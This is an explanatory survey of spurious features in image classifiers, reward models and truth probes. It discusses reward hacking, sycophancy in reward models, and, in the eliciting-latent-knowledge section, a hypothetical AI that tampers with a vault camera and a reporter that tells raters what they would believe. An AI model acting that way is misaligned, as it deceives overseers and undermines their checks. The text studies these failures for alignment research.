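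Kirichenko and colleagues made this kind of change by freezing the earlier layers and training a new last layer on a small set with the same number of images from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 75 to about 93 per cent, slightly above their figure for group DRO. Their ordinary networks started with higher accuracy than Sagawa's because the training settings were different. The method also made much larger image networks rely less on backgrounds and textures, and it took only minutes on one processor.

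This result shows that, on Waterbirds, most of the problem was in how the last layer weighted the features. It doesn't show that networks always learn the intended feature. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds. In the block experiments of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, networks without pretraining ignored the more complex features completely, and a new last layer can't use a feature that the earlier layers don't compute.

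A network can also mix object and background features in the same unit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues proved in *Feature Contamination* (2024) that certain small networks learn background features even when the background is uncorrelated with the label. As a unit learns to detect one class, it responds more often to images of that class, so training also makes it respond to whatever else those images contain. When backgrounds later change, the unit's response to the object changes too. The last layer can only scale the unit's whole output, so it may be unable to separate the object from its background.

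### When nobody has labelled the background

Both group DRO and last-layer retraining require someone to label the background as well as the bird. The background label is a form of feature specification, because it identifies a feature that the bird label does not refer to. (Trainers can also label the features a model should use, such as the shape of a bird's beak.) Group DRO needs background labels for the whole training set, while last-layer retraining needs them only for the small balanced set.

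Several methods try to avoid the need for background labels on the training images. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a network briefly and collects the training images it gets wrong. Because networks tend to learn the easier feature first, many of these images show birds on unusual backgrounds. The method then trains a second network on the full set, counting the collected images many times. On Waterbirds, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for ordinary training and 91.4 per cent for group DRO.

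But the method still needed some background labels. The researchers used them in a separate validation set to decide how long to train the first network and how much weight to give its mistakes. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5 per cent.

This dependence is hard to avoid. A validation set in which 95 per cent of the birds match their backgrounds will favour settings that produce a background detector, unless someone identifies the exceptions. Teney and colleagues likewise needed a test set from elsewhere or an expert's knowledge to choose among their models. *Feature Contamination* cites broader comparisons of methods for handling distribution shift, in which none clearly beat ordinary training once all of them were tuned under the same conditions.

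### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds has one known shortcut, but real photographs can contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a data set with two shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a second object in the picture usually match the type of car. Training methods that were given labels for only one of these shortcuts reduced the network's reliance on it but increased its reliance on the other.

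If the background and a second object each match the label on 95 per cent of the images, balancing the backgrounds makes the background useless for predicting the label, but the second object still gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Unless the network has learned to recognise the car itself well, it can reduce the loss effectively by relying more on the second object. Trainers of reward models have seen the same kind of substitution.

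Li and colleagues also found an unexpected shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its pictures of cartons have a faint watermark in Chinese characters, and networks had learned to associate the watermark with cartons. Adding it to other photographs made a wide range of networks less accurate. Some training methods designed to reduce reliance on backgrounds or textures made networks more sensitive to the watermark. The usual tests didn't include the watermark, so they could not have revealed this side effect.

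Training on the edited X-rays had a side effect. Cooke and colleagues' tool added only one disease at a time, and the network began to underpredict a disease when another was present, whereas before the editing, the presence of one disease had been a misleading sign that others were there too.

Removing a correlation can also discard useful information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that a hospital or scanner may be associated with a disease's severity or visibility, as well as with irrelevant details of the image. Forcing a model to ignore the hospital entirely may therefore make it worse at diagnosis. Hospital labels can't determine how much of the correlation to keep, so that decision needs medical knowledge.

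### Large pretrained models

Training on more varied images has generally helped more than specialised training methods. The best-known example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions. *Feature Contamination* reports that CLIP still resists distribution shift when researchers remove images resembling the test data from its training set, so having seen the test images can't fully explain its resistance.

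The same work shows that this advantage is hard to copy. The researchers trained new networks to reproduce CLIP's internal features on a narrower set of images. They matched CLIP on images like those in their training data, but on several shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the robustness gap between CLIP and ordinary networks, and they did worse on some other tests.

CLIP models can still rely on backgrounds. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings. One CLIP model recognised about 98 per cent of polar bears on snow but only 71 per cent on grass. The researchers chose surroundings that lowered a CLIP model's accuracy, so the test shows that the weakness exists but probably exaggerates how often it matters.

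General-purpose models that accept both images and text have similar problems with medical images. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examined which visual concepts influenced one such model when it classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the most important was "wiring", which includes pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. Like a chest drain, these show that a doctor was already worried about the patient.

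A model may even answer without using the image. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) selected medical questions that should have been impossible to answer from the text alone, then removed the pictures. GPT-5 answered 66 per cent correctly with the pictures. Without them, most of the models tested still scored well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The exception was GPT-4o, which scored 3.4 per cent because it often refused to answer.

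## Reward models that learned length, agreement and style

In preference data, answer length is often a spurious cue, like the background in Waterbirds. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on three comparisons, and in each one the better answer makes more correct points and is longer.

| Comparison | Correct points, better and worse | Words, better and worse | Gap in points | Gap in words ÷ 10 |
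|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 50 and 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 40 and 30 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 and 1 | 70 and 40 | 3 | 3 |

One possible score is the number of correct points in an answer, and another is the number of words divided by ten. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. These differences are the same under both scoring methods, so both have a total loss of 0.49.

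Now a user asks a question with a short answer. Response A makes three correct points in 20 words, and response B makes one correct point in 70 words. A's quality score is 2 higher than B's, which gives A an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Its length score is 5 lower, which gives it a 0.7 per cent chance.

### Biases in current reward models

In 2023, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al.) linked reward models' preference for length to the wordiness of the chatbots trained on them. The same year, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al.) showed that reward models often score a response that agrees with the user above a correct one. Sycophancy means excessive agreement or flattery. Developers have since curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers.

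In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested for remaining biases in four recent reward models and an older one based on a network called DeBERTa. One of the recent models led the leaderboard at the time for RewardBench 2, which measures how often a reward model gives the best response the highest score.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with three generated answers: a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A model that judges only correctness should prefer each correct version to the wrong answer equally often. DeBERTa did no better than chance when comparing the shorter correct answer with the wrong one, but it usually preferred the padded answer to the wrong one. Several of the newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the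 correct one was padded, apparently because data curation had overcorrected for length bias.

A simple correlation between length and score could have hidden this. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, still gave higher scores to longer responses across RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27, but longer responses in a benchmark may be better. The padded answers are disambiguating examples because they separate length from correctness.

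To test for agreement, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that each reward model answered correctly without a suggested answer, then added one to the user's message. The ideal figures in this table are 0 and 100 per cent.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
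| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Some of the errors may come from the changed wording of the question rather than a preference for agreement, since most of the models also lost accuracy when the suggestion was correct. But AllenAI-Llama-8B lost almost no accuracy when the suggestion was correct, and it still followed the wrong suggestion more than half the time.

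The models also penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average, and all five models scored blunt wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Style had a subtler effect. To estimate whose style a response resembled, the researchers measured how predictable it was to one language model compared with a panel of others. This relative predictability had an average correlation with reward of only about 0.1, but for particular language models the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 in size, enough to account for 4 to 16 per cent of the variation in the reward ranking.

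Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining the reward model. They averaged the model's internal activity for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction p. They then replaced the activity h for each response with h − (p·h)p, which deletes the part of h that lies along p. If p is (1, 0) and h is (3, 5), the result is (0, 5). This method reduced the length and hedging biases, and in some models the answer-position bias, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent at worst. It failed for agreement, because deleting the agreement direction made the models reject good suggestions along with bad ones. This suggests that the models represent "the user said so" and "this is right" in overlapping ways.

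### Edits and benchmark patterns

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes failures that don't depend on an obvious feature such as length. The researchers found the words that most influenced a reward model's score, asked GPT-4o to replace them with near-synonyms, and repeated this until the model reversed its preference. In another test, they ended the better response with a warning that it might be harmful, and the worse one with a sentence calling it helpful and safe. They found reversals in two recent Skywork models and in Beaver-7B, a model trained for safety.

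These results show that such reversals exist but not how common they are, because the researchers searched for edits that caused them and reported the successes. Some edits also changed more than the wording. One rewrite turned a sympathetic remark about drinking into a breezy one that began with "Wow", and a person might reasonably give that a lower score. Adding a warning that an answer may be misleading also changes the answer's meaning.

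The researchers then trained a correction that adjusts the score using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. For Skywork-Llama-8B on questions about harmful behaviour, it corrected 81.3 per cent of the reversals caused by appended phrases but only 20.5 per cent of those caused by rewording, because a stock phrase changes the model's internal activity more consistently than scattered synonyms do.

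*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such patterns, which is slow by hand. A language model proposes surface patterns as short true-or-false programs, such as "contains more than five list items", and statistical tests keep those that predict the label in two separate parts of the data. In the safety questions of RewardBench 2, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, meaning the odds of the associated label were 161 times as high when the pattern was present. In the subset built from equally good answers, length still had an odds ratio of 2.0. The predictive pattern was the use of headings for factual questions and a teacher-like opening for mathematics. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the tests.

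Ravuru and Srivastava describe these patterns as known reward-model biases, but they tested no reward model on RewardBench 2, and a model may not use a pattern that is present in the data. On a different task, they tested two classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and neither relied on a word pattern with an odds ratio of 10. The refusal pattern may not be spurious, since declining is often the right response to a dangerous request. Still, a reward model could earn part of its RewardBench 2 score by using these patterns.

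### Optimisation makes rare errors common

A reward model's rare errors, like the smile detector's, become more frequent once another system searches for high scores. Here that system is the chatbot in training, which researchers call the policy.

The usual training objective maximises the average score minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the original language model. Its exact solution is

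new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(score / β).

Suppose the original model gives a confident but wrong answer once in 1,000 tries, and the reward model overrates such answers by 5 points relative to other answers. With β = 1, training multiplies their odds by e⁵, or about 148, so they make up 13 per cent of the new policy's answers. With β = 0.5, the factor is e¹⁰ and their share is 96 per cent. Yet an audit of 500 answers from the original model has a 61 per cent chance of containing no such answers.

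Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically, and get the same result on any ranking benchmark, yet produce policies that are wrong 13 per cent and 96 per cent of the time.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that reward models with similar ranking accuracy can produce policies of very different quality. They trained several reward models on pairs of mathematical solutions, then trained a policy against each one. A standard reward model ranked 67.9 per cent of the test pairs correctly, and InfoRM, a method designed to filter out irrelevant information, ranked 66.1 per cent correctly. The original language model solved 66.9 per cent of the problems. After training with the standard reward model it solved 67.8 per cent, but after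 training with InfoRM it solved only 48.0 per cent. InfoRM's scores and the policy's real accuracy diverged sharply during training, a typical sign of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what the score should measure.

### Subtracting a bias

The obvious way to correct a known bias is to estimate how much it contributes to the score and subtract that amount. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analyse this correction in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Two of them also led *One Bias After Another*.

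The operation starts with a set of audit responses and a list of measurable features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as length and expressed confidence. A linear regression finds the weights g that best reproduce the reward model's score r from these features. To correct for feature i, the trainer uses the new score

r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ.

After the correction, repeating the regression on the same responses gives length a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The correction therefore guarantees that a check for length bias on the audit data will pass.

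The policy can still change in unexpected ways, because features vary together in its answers. If the features of the original model's answers follow a normal distribution, training shifts the average of feature j by

(1/β) × the sum over k of cov(φⱼ, φₖ) × gₖ,

where cov is the covariance, which is positive when two features tend to rise together. Suppose that β, the weights on length and confidence, and the variances are all 1. Suppose also that longer answers contain more hedging, so the covariance between length and confidence is −0.5.

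| | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| After removing the weight on length | −0.5 | 1 |

The reward for confidence is the same in both rows, but confidence rises twice as much after the length correction. Rewarding length had indirectly encouraged hedging, so removing that reward also removed the restraint on confidence. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Similarly, suppressing one shortcut on UrbanCars strengthened another, but here the change appears only after policy training.

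### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, and the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward model's score for every 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and trained the chatbot for 600 steps, with four random seeds for each of three values of λ.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
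|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and the rate at which the chatbot gave in to users did not change by a statistically significant amount. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at the level of the untrained chatbot, so the changes came from the penalty rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

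The cause of the fall in accuracy is less certain. *Reward Bias Substitution* attributes it to less hedging, since the length penalty discouraged the extra words and the reward model already scored hedges lower. This agrees with the penalty for doubt that Fein and colleagues measured in the same reward model. But confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and a chatbot trained to be brief may also skip the reasoning that would have led it to the right answer. The experiment used a fixed penalty instead of an estimated weight, so part of the damage may come from penalising length too heavily. It also involved only one small chatbot and one reward model.

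Length and agreement are linked too. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Telling people they are wrong seems to take more explanation, so a length penalty might also discourage models from doing so. The training experiment did not find this effect.

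### One audit, four outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only from the audit responses can always reveal whether a correction worked, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. By the covariance formula, removing a positive weight on length lowers the average of other features that covary positively with length and raises the average of those that covary negatively. The audit can miss these shifts because the covariances depend on the language model that the developer trains, while the audit responses may come from somewhere else.

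Take accuracy as the true goal and confidence as the only other spurious feature. Four language models could then respond to the same correction in four ways:

| Longer answers from the original model are | Confidence after the correction | Accuracy after the correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| less accurate, equally confident | same | higher | success |
| less accurate, less confident | higher | higher | success with a side effect |
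| more accurate, less confident | higher | lower | substitution |
| more accurate, equally confident | same | lower | overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and audit data, so the audit scores are identical. The proof in *Reward Bias Substitution* also keeps these three inputs fixed and varies only the original language model.

The theorem shows that an audit can fail completely, not that audits are usually uninformative. It also assumes that the audited responses come from a different source than the policy. A developer who audits responses from the language model itself could in principle predict the result of training by weighting each response by e^(score / β), but the answers that training will make common may be too rare to appear in the sample.

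Published corrections do fail in this way. In 2025 Huang and colleagues proposed fitting a curve to the relationship between length and reward, then subtracting it. Lamparth and colleagues applied this to five reward models on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. Across answers pooled from all prompts, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. A policy only chooses between answers to the same prompt, so the pooled figure measured the wrong thing. Using the corrected scores to pick the best of many sampled answers improved AlpacaEval results for two reward models and worsened them for two others.

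Fein and colleagues' direction-deleting method did better in a similar test. It cut the average size of the correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the AlpacaEval results for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the survey's own re-tests. Twelve others measured the trained policy and found an improvement, but did not report the effect on a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in the policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, which a length penalty is especially likely to change. The published results therefore can't rule out substitution, though the survey doesn't show that these methods failed.

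### Causal and factored reward models

Another approach is to try to build a reward model that never uses the spurious feature. ODIN (2024) has separate outputs for quality and length, so its designers had to name length in advance. Yang and colleagues designed CausalRM to avoid the need to name spurious features in advance. It splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts, which they call causal and non-causal, and calculates the score from the causal part alone.

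The network is trained so that the causal part predicts people's choices while carrying as little information as possible. Together, the two parts must contain enough information to reconstruct the original description. A separate predictor is trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, and the network is trained to make those predictions fail.

Yang and colleagues report that CausalRM ranked 70.1 per cent of the mathematical pairs correctly. The policy trained with it solved 74.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 67.8 per cent for the policy trained with the standard reward model. CausalRM's average score hardly varied with the length of the solution. In a dialogue test, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the preferred training responses and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. When the phrase later appeared at random, the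 standard reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than that of a model trained on clean data, while CausalRM's was only 1.7 points lower. The researchers call this a test of sycophancy, but a stock opening is much easier to isolate than agreement with a user's opinion.

CausalRM's objectives don't identify causes. In the three comparisons at the start of this section, length predicts every choice, so the causal part can use it. The objective for the non-causal part removes anything that predicts people's choices, including length, which that part was meant to hold. The limit on information favours whichever sufficient feature takes less information to encode, and that may well be length. CausalRM's results are therefore evidence of a useful inductive bias on these data sets, but they don't show that it can distinguish causes from correlations.

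Lamparth and colleagues set out the further assumptions needed to identify the cause. The data must contain a varied enough mix of feature combinations, including short good answers and long bad ones. There must be no hidden factor that influences both a feature and the quality of the answer, and the effects of different features must not happen to cancel out. Preference data alone can't confirm that all of these assumptions hold.

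Some methods add the missing information by hand. One pairs each prompt with responses written for other prompts and labels those responses as worse. This teaches the reward model to give a low score to a polished answer to the wrong question, whatever its length or format. The rule is a feature specification because it makes the label depend on how the response relates to the prompt. The method works only to the extent that the rule is true, and it doesn't address features such as agreement, which also depend on the prompt.

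Length is also hard to correct for because it can improve quality directly, by making room for detail, as well as correlate with hedging and other features. When it does improve quality, a correction that removes its whole effect will lower quality, however much data the trainer has. Making the correction smaller helps if it was only too strong, but not if it removes something people value.

### Testing the trained policy

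Lamparth and colleagues recommend judging a correction by the policy it produces. The developer optimises one policy against the original score and another against the corrected score, then compares the two policies' true quality and their averages for the other spurious features. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough to tell the four outcomes apart. They advise tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, reporting any change in the overall scale of the scores, and repeating the test with at least two language models from different families.

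They don't report how much compute this takes, but each correction requires at least four optimised policies, one before and one after for each of two language models. Their experiment took 12 training runs, with four seeds for each of three penalties. Best-of-N sampling takes less compute. It generates N answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Fein and colleagues used 64 answers to each of 512 prompts, so they had 32,768 answers to generate and score. But this method applies less optimisation pressure than training can. If the original model gives an overrated answer once in 1,000 tries, a batch of 64 contains at least one about 6 per cent of the time, whereas training in the earlier example raised the share of overrated answers to as much as 96 per cent.

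The test can also detect substitution only among the features that the developer measures, so a policy that passes may have shifted to an unmeasured one. The proof requires a measure of true quality, which exists for mathematics problems and trivia questions. For open-ended requests, someone has to judge the optimised policy's answers, which may be especially hard because training selected them for their appeal to a model of human approval.

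## Labels only for cases that people can judge

When a person supplies every label, that person's judgement is always a spurious feature alongside the intended one, truth. "This is true" and "this person would judge it true" predict the same label for every example the person labels correctly. A trainer can balance a dataset so that labels don't correlate with an answer's length or an X-ray's hospital, but can't use balancing to separate truth from the labeller's judgement, because that judgement produces the label.

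### A strawberry, its image and its judge

In *Goal-concept identification*, Yudkowsky asks how to request a strawberry from a machine and get a real one rather than a plastic one. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* explains that a trainer who shows a strawberry to a machine with a webcam means the object that caused the image, but the machine receives only pixels and may learn that a strawberry is a certain arrangement of them. It could then meet its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of its camera. The trainer's concept is of a different feature type from the pixel concept because it describes the world rather than sense data.

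In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky also considers the person who gives the labels. One user puts objects on a pedestal in front of the webcam, and a second user, the judge, presses a button when she sees a strawberry there. Suppose the judge is in the room and can also see the webcam.

| Event | Strawberry-like image | Real strawberry | Judge believes it is one | Button pressed |
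|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry on the pedestal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scarf on the pedestal | no | no | no | no |
| Photograph of a strawberry held up to the webcam | yes | no | no | no |
| Convincing plastic strawberry | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Scarf on the pedestal, and the judge slips and hits the button | no | no | no | yes |

The last column gives the label. The photograph is a disambiguating example that counts against the image feature, because the judge can see more than the webcam shows. The plastic strawberry should separate "real strawberry" from "the judge believes it is a real strawberry", but the judge labels it "yes", so it counts against "real strawberry", the feature the trainer wants.

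The same is true of any question. Let T be the true answer and J the judge's verdict, which becomes the label. No label from this judge can favour a rule that predicts T over one that predicts J, because the label fits both rules when T and J agree and only the second when they differ.

A learner may still settle on the true rule, T, if T is simpler than the judge's rule. Marty and colleagues' compression theory, which weighs a rule's length against its errors, gives a rough estimate of how long this would last. Suppose that the judge's rule, including her mistakes, takes 10,000 more bits to describe than T, and that she errs on 1 per cent of examples. Those errors add about 0.08 bits per label to T's total, so the judge's rule has the smaller total after about 124,000 labels. More careful labelling delays the switch, to about 877,000 labels if she errs on 0.1 per cent.

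Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. If a learner models the whole chain of causes from the strawberry farm to the button, the rule that best fits the labels will always be "whatever gets the button pressed". A learner that models fruit but not people can't find that rule, so the problem may first appear when a more capable system replaces it.

### Two reporters that give the same answers

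The best-known version of this problem comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor works out what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video people rate highly. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce a video that looks just as good. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state, or it could not predict the video correctly.

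The trainers therefore attach a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

Two very different reporters fit those labels and so give identical answers in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. When a camera trick is good enough to fool people, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

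Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that a network would learn the translator, since the predictor has already done most of the computation the translator needs. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they test each proposal by looking for any coherent scenario in which it fails.

Better labels can rule out a reporter that simulates a careless observer, but not one that simulates a thorough person. Suppose the vault's camera software has a hundred weaknesses, and a person plans the tampering, operates the vault and then labels the result. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks to check only 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator's label is correct, and a reporter that simulates this observer gets it wrong. A reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred gets it right. It fails only when the tampering exploits something nobody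 understands, such as an unknown effect in the physics of transistors, and no person can label that case. AI assistants could explain more to people, but Christiano and colleagues see no guarantee that these explanations can keep up with what the predictor learns for the same amount of computation.

Their other approach is to change the learner's bias. A penalty on complexity seems to favour the translator, because it only has to locate each human concept in the predictor, whereas a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. This advantage may disappear as the predictor grows, since the size of the human model is fixed but the translation may become more complicated as the predictor's concepts move further from ours.

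A penalty could also discourage the reporter from using the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether he will take it. A reporter can save computation by answering "safe" at that point, without using the video. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A simulator can pass by using that state as a random number to choose among the situations a person would consider consistent with the video.

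These counterexamples show that nobody has a guarantee, but they aren't evidence about how often real networks learn to simulate their labellers. Christiano and colleagues left open the possibility that a penalty on computation, combined with a well-chosen data set, might work, because the translator can reuse computation that the predictor has already done.

### Saying that the label is about the world

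A trainer could state, along with the labels, that they describe the world rather than the picture. This would rule out the pixel pattern, and so also the machine that holds a photograph up to its own webcam. It wouldn't rule out the judge's belief or the pressed button, because brains and buttons are also part of the world. To rule those out, the trainer would have to say that the label describes the object on the pedestal.

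A learner can use that statement only if it represents objects separately from the images they cause, and if the trainer can direct the learner to that part of its model. Arbital proposes a test for such a learner. The learner should have a model of causes in its environment, be able to learn concepts at any level of that model, including sense data, and be able to fake its own inputs. It passes if it pursues the real object even when faking the inputs would be easier. Yudkowsky suggests also requiring the learner to connect the object directly to the label, without using its model of the judge or of the button.

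The learner can satisfy this restriction and still learn the wrong feature. "Has the shape, colour and shine that would convince this judge" is formally a property of the object, and it explains why the plastic strawberry got a "yes", while "grew on a strawberry plant" does not. Yudkowsky expects a capable learner to include a model of the judge in its description of the fruit because doing so improves the fit. The labels therefore don't enforce the stated feature type, and each label from a fooled judge is evidence against it. Yudkowsky does not consider the problem hopeless, because a trainer might cap the complexity of the strawberry concept once the learner has a good one, or force everything the learner infers about the judge into a separate part of its model.

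In *Finding gliders in the game of life*, Christiano (2022) tries to identify the feature by its usual cause instead of by labels. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five switched-on cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Scientists who can't see the grid have two sensors, each of which fires on 0.1 per cent of time steps. If the sensors were independent, the first would fire and the second would follow exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001 per cent of steps. This happens on 0.01 per cent of steps, a hundred times as often, so the scientists guess that something travels between the sensors.

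They train a model to predict the readings, then search inside it for explanations that account for nearly all of this correlation, say 99.9 per cent. When the pattern appears again, they count it as a glider only if every such explanation also covers the new case. Rare causes fail this test because an explanation can leave them out and still account for nearly all of the correlation.

To identify strawberries, the method would look for the usual reason why a certain shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour occur together. It would reject a laboratory imitation, however convincing, provided that such imitations are very rare in the training data. It would also reject an atom-for-atom copy and a berry from a plant grown with a synthesised genome. Christiano accepts these rejections, but many people might not. A berry that a robot picked should count, but if robots have never picked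 strawberries before, that depends on a refinement he can't yet make precise. He says he is not sure the approach will work.

### Probes for truth

Researchers have looked for something like the direct translator in real language models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained probes for truth, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The training used no labels, which avoids copying the labellers' mistakes.

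Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". It subtracts the average activity for each kind of statement, to remove the difference between the words themselves. A linear probe then gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises the two probabilities for not adding up to 1, and the second discourages setting both near 0.5. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.01. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25, and if both are 0.9, it is 0.64 + 0.81.

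Across ten data sets and five language models, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for probes trained on correct labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The loss can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

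A probe that tracks truth can reach zero on this loss, but so can one that tracks any other yes-or-no property of the question, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Let h be such a property, for example whether the question has an even number of letters, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. If h is 1, the loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + 0 = 0, and if h is 0, it is [0 − (1 − 1)]² + 0 = 0. The probe that training finds therefore depends on training's inductive bias, which tends to favour whatever stands out most in the model's activity.

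Farquhar and colleagues then made other features stand out. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and trained probes on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to 50 per cent, and many of them predicted the added word instead, some perfectly. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a third test, Alice answered wrongly whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes matched her wrong answers on texts about companies while classifying other texts well. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

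The experiments with Alice resemble the human simulator, because representing what people believe can help a language model predict what they write. The evidence is not conclusive, though. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe in the explicit-opinion test might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the proposed answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the general weakness that the method assumes truth is the most prominent feature left after it removes the difference between "yes" and "no".

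Probes trained on correct labels did well in all of these experiments. But someone has to know the correct labels, so the usefulness of such a probe depends on whether it still works on questions unlike those in its training set.

### How far truth probes transfer

Recent papers disagree about how well truth probes generalise. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generalise well across changes in, for example, logical form and source of knowledge. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes mostly failed on tasks they weren't trained on, although they did transfer among three sets of factual questions. The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. The second paper's title also overstates its result, because the paper counts two directions as nearly orthogonal if their cosine similarity is below 0.5. Orthogonal directions are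 90 degrees apart, and a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of only 60 degrees.

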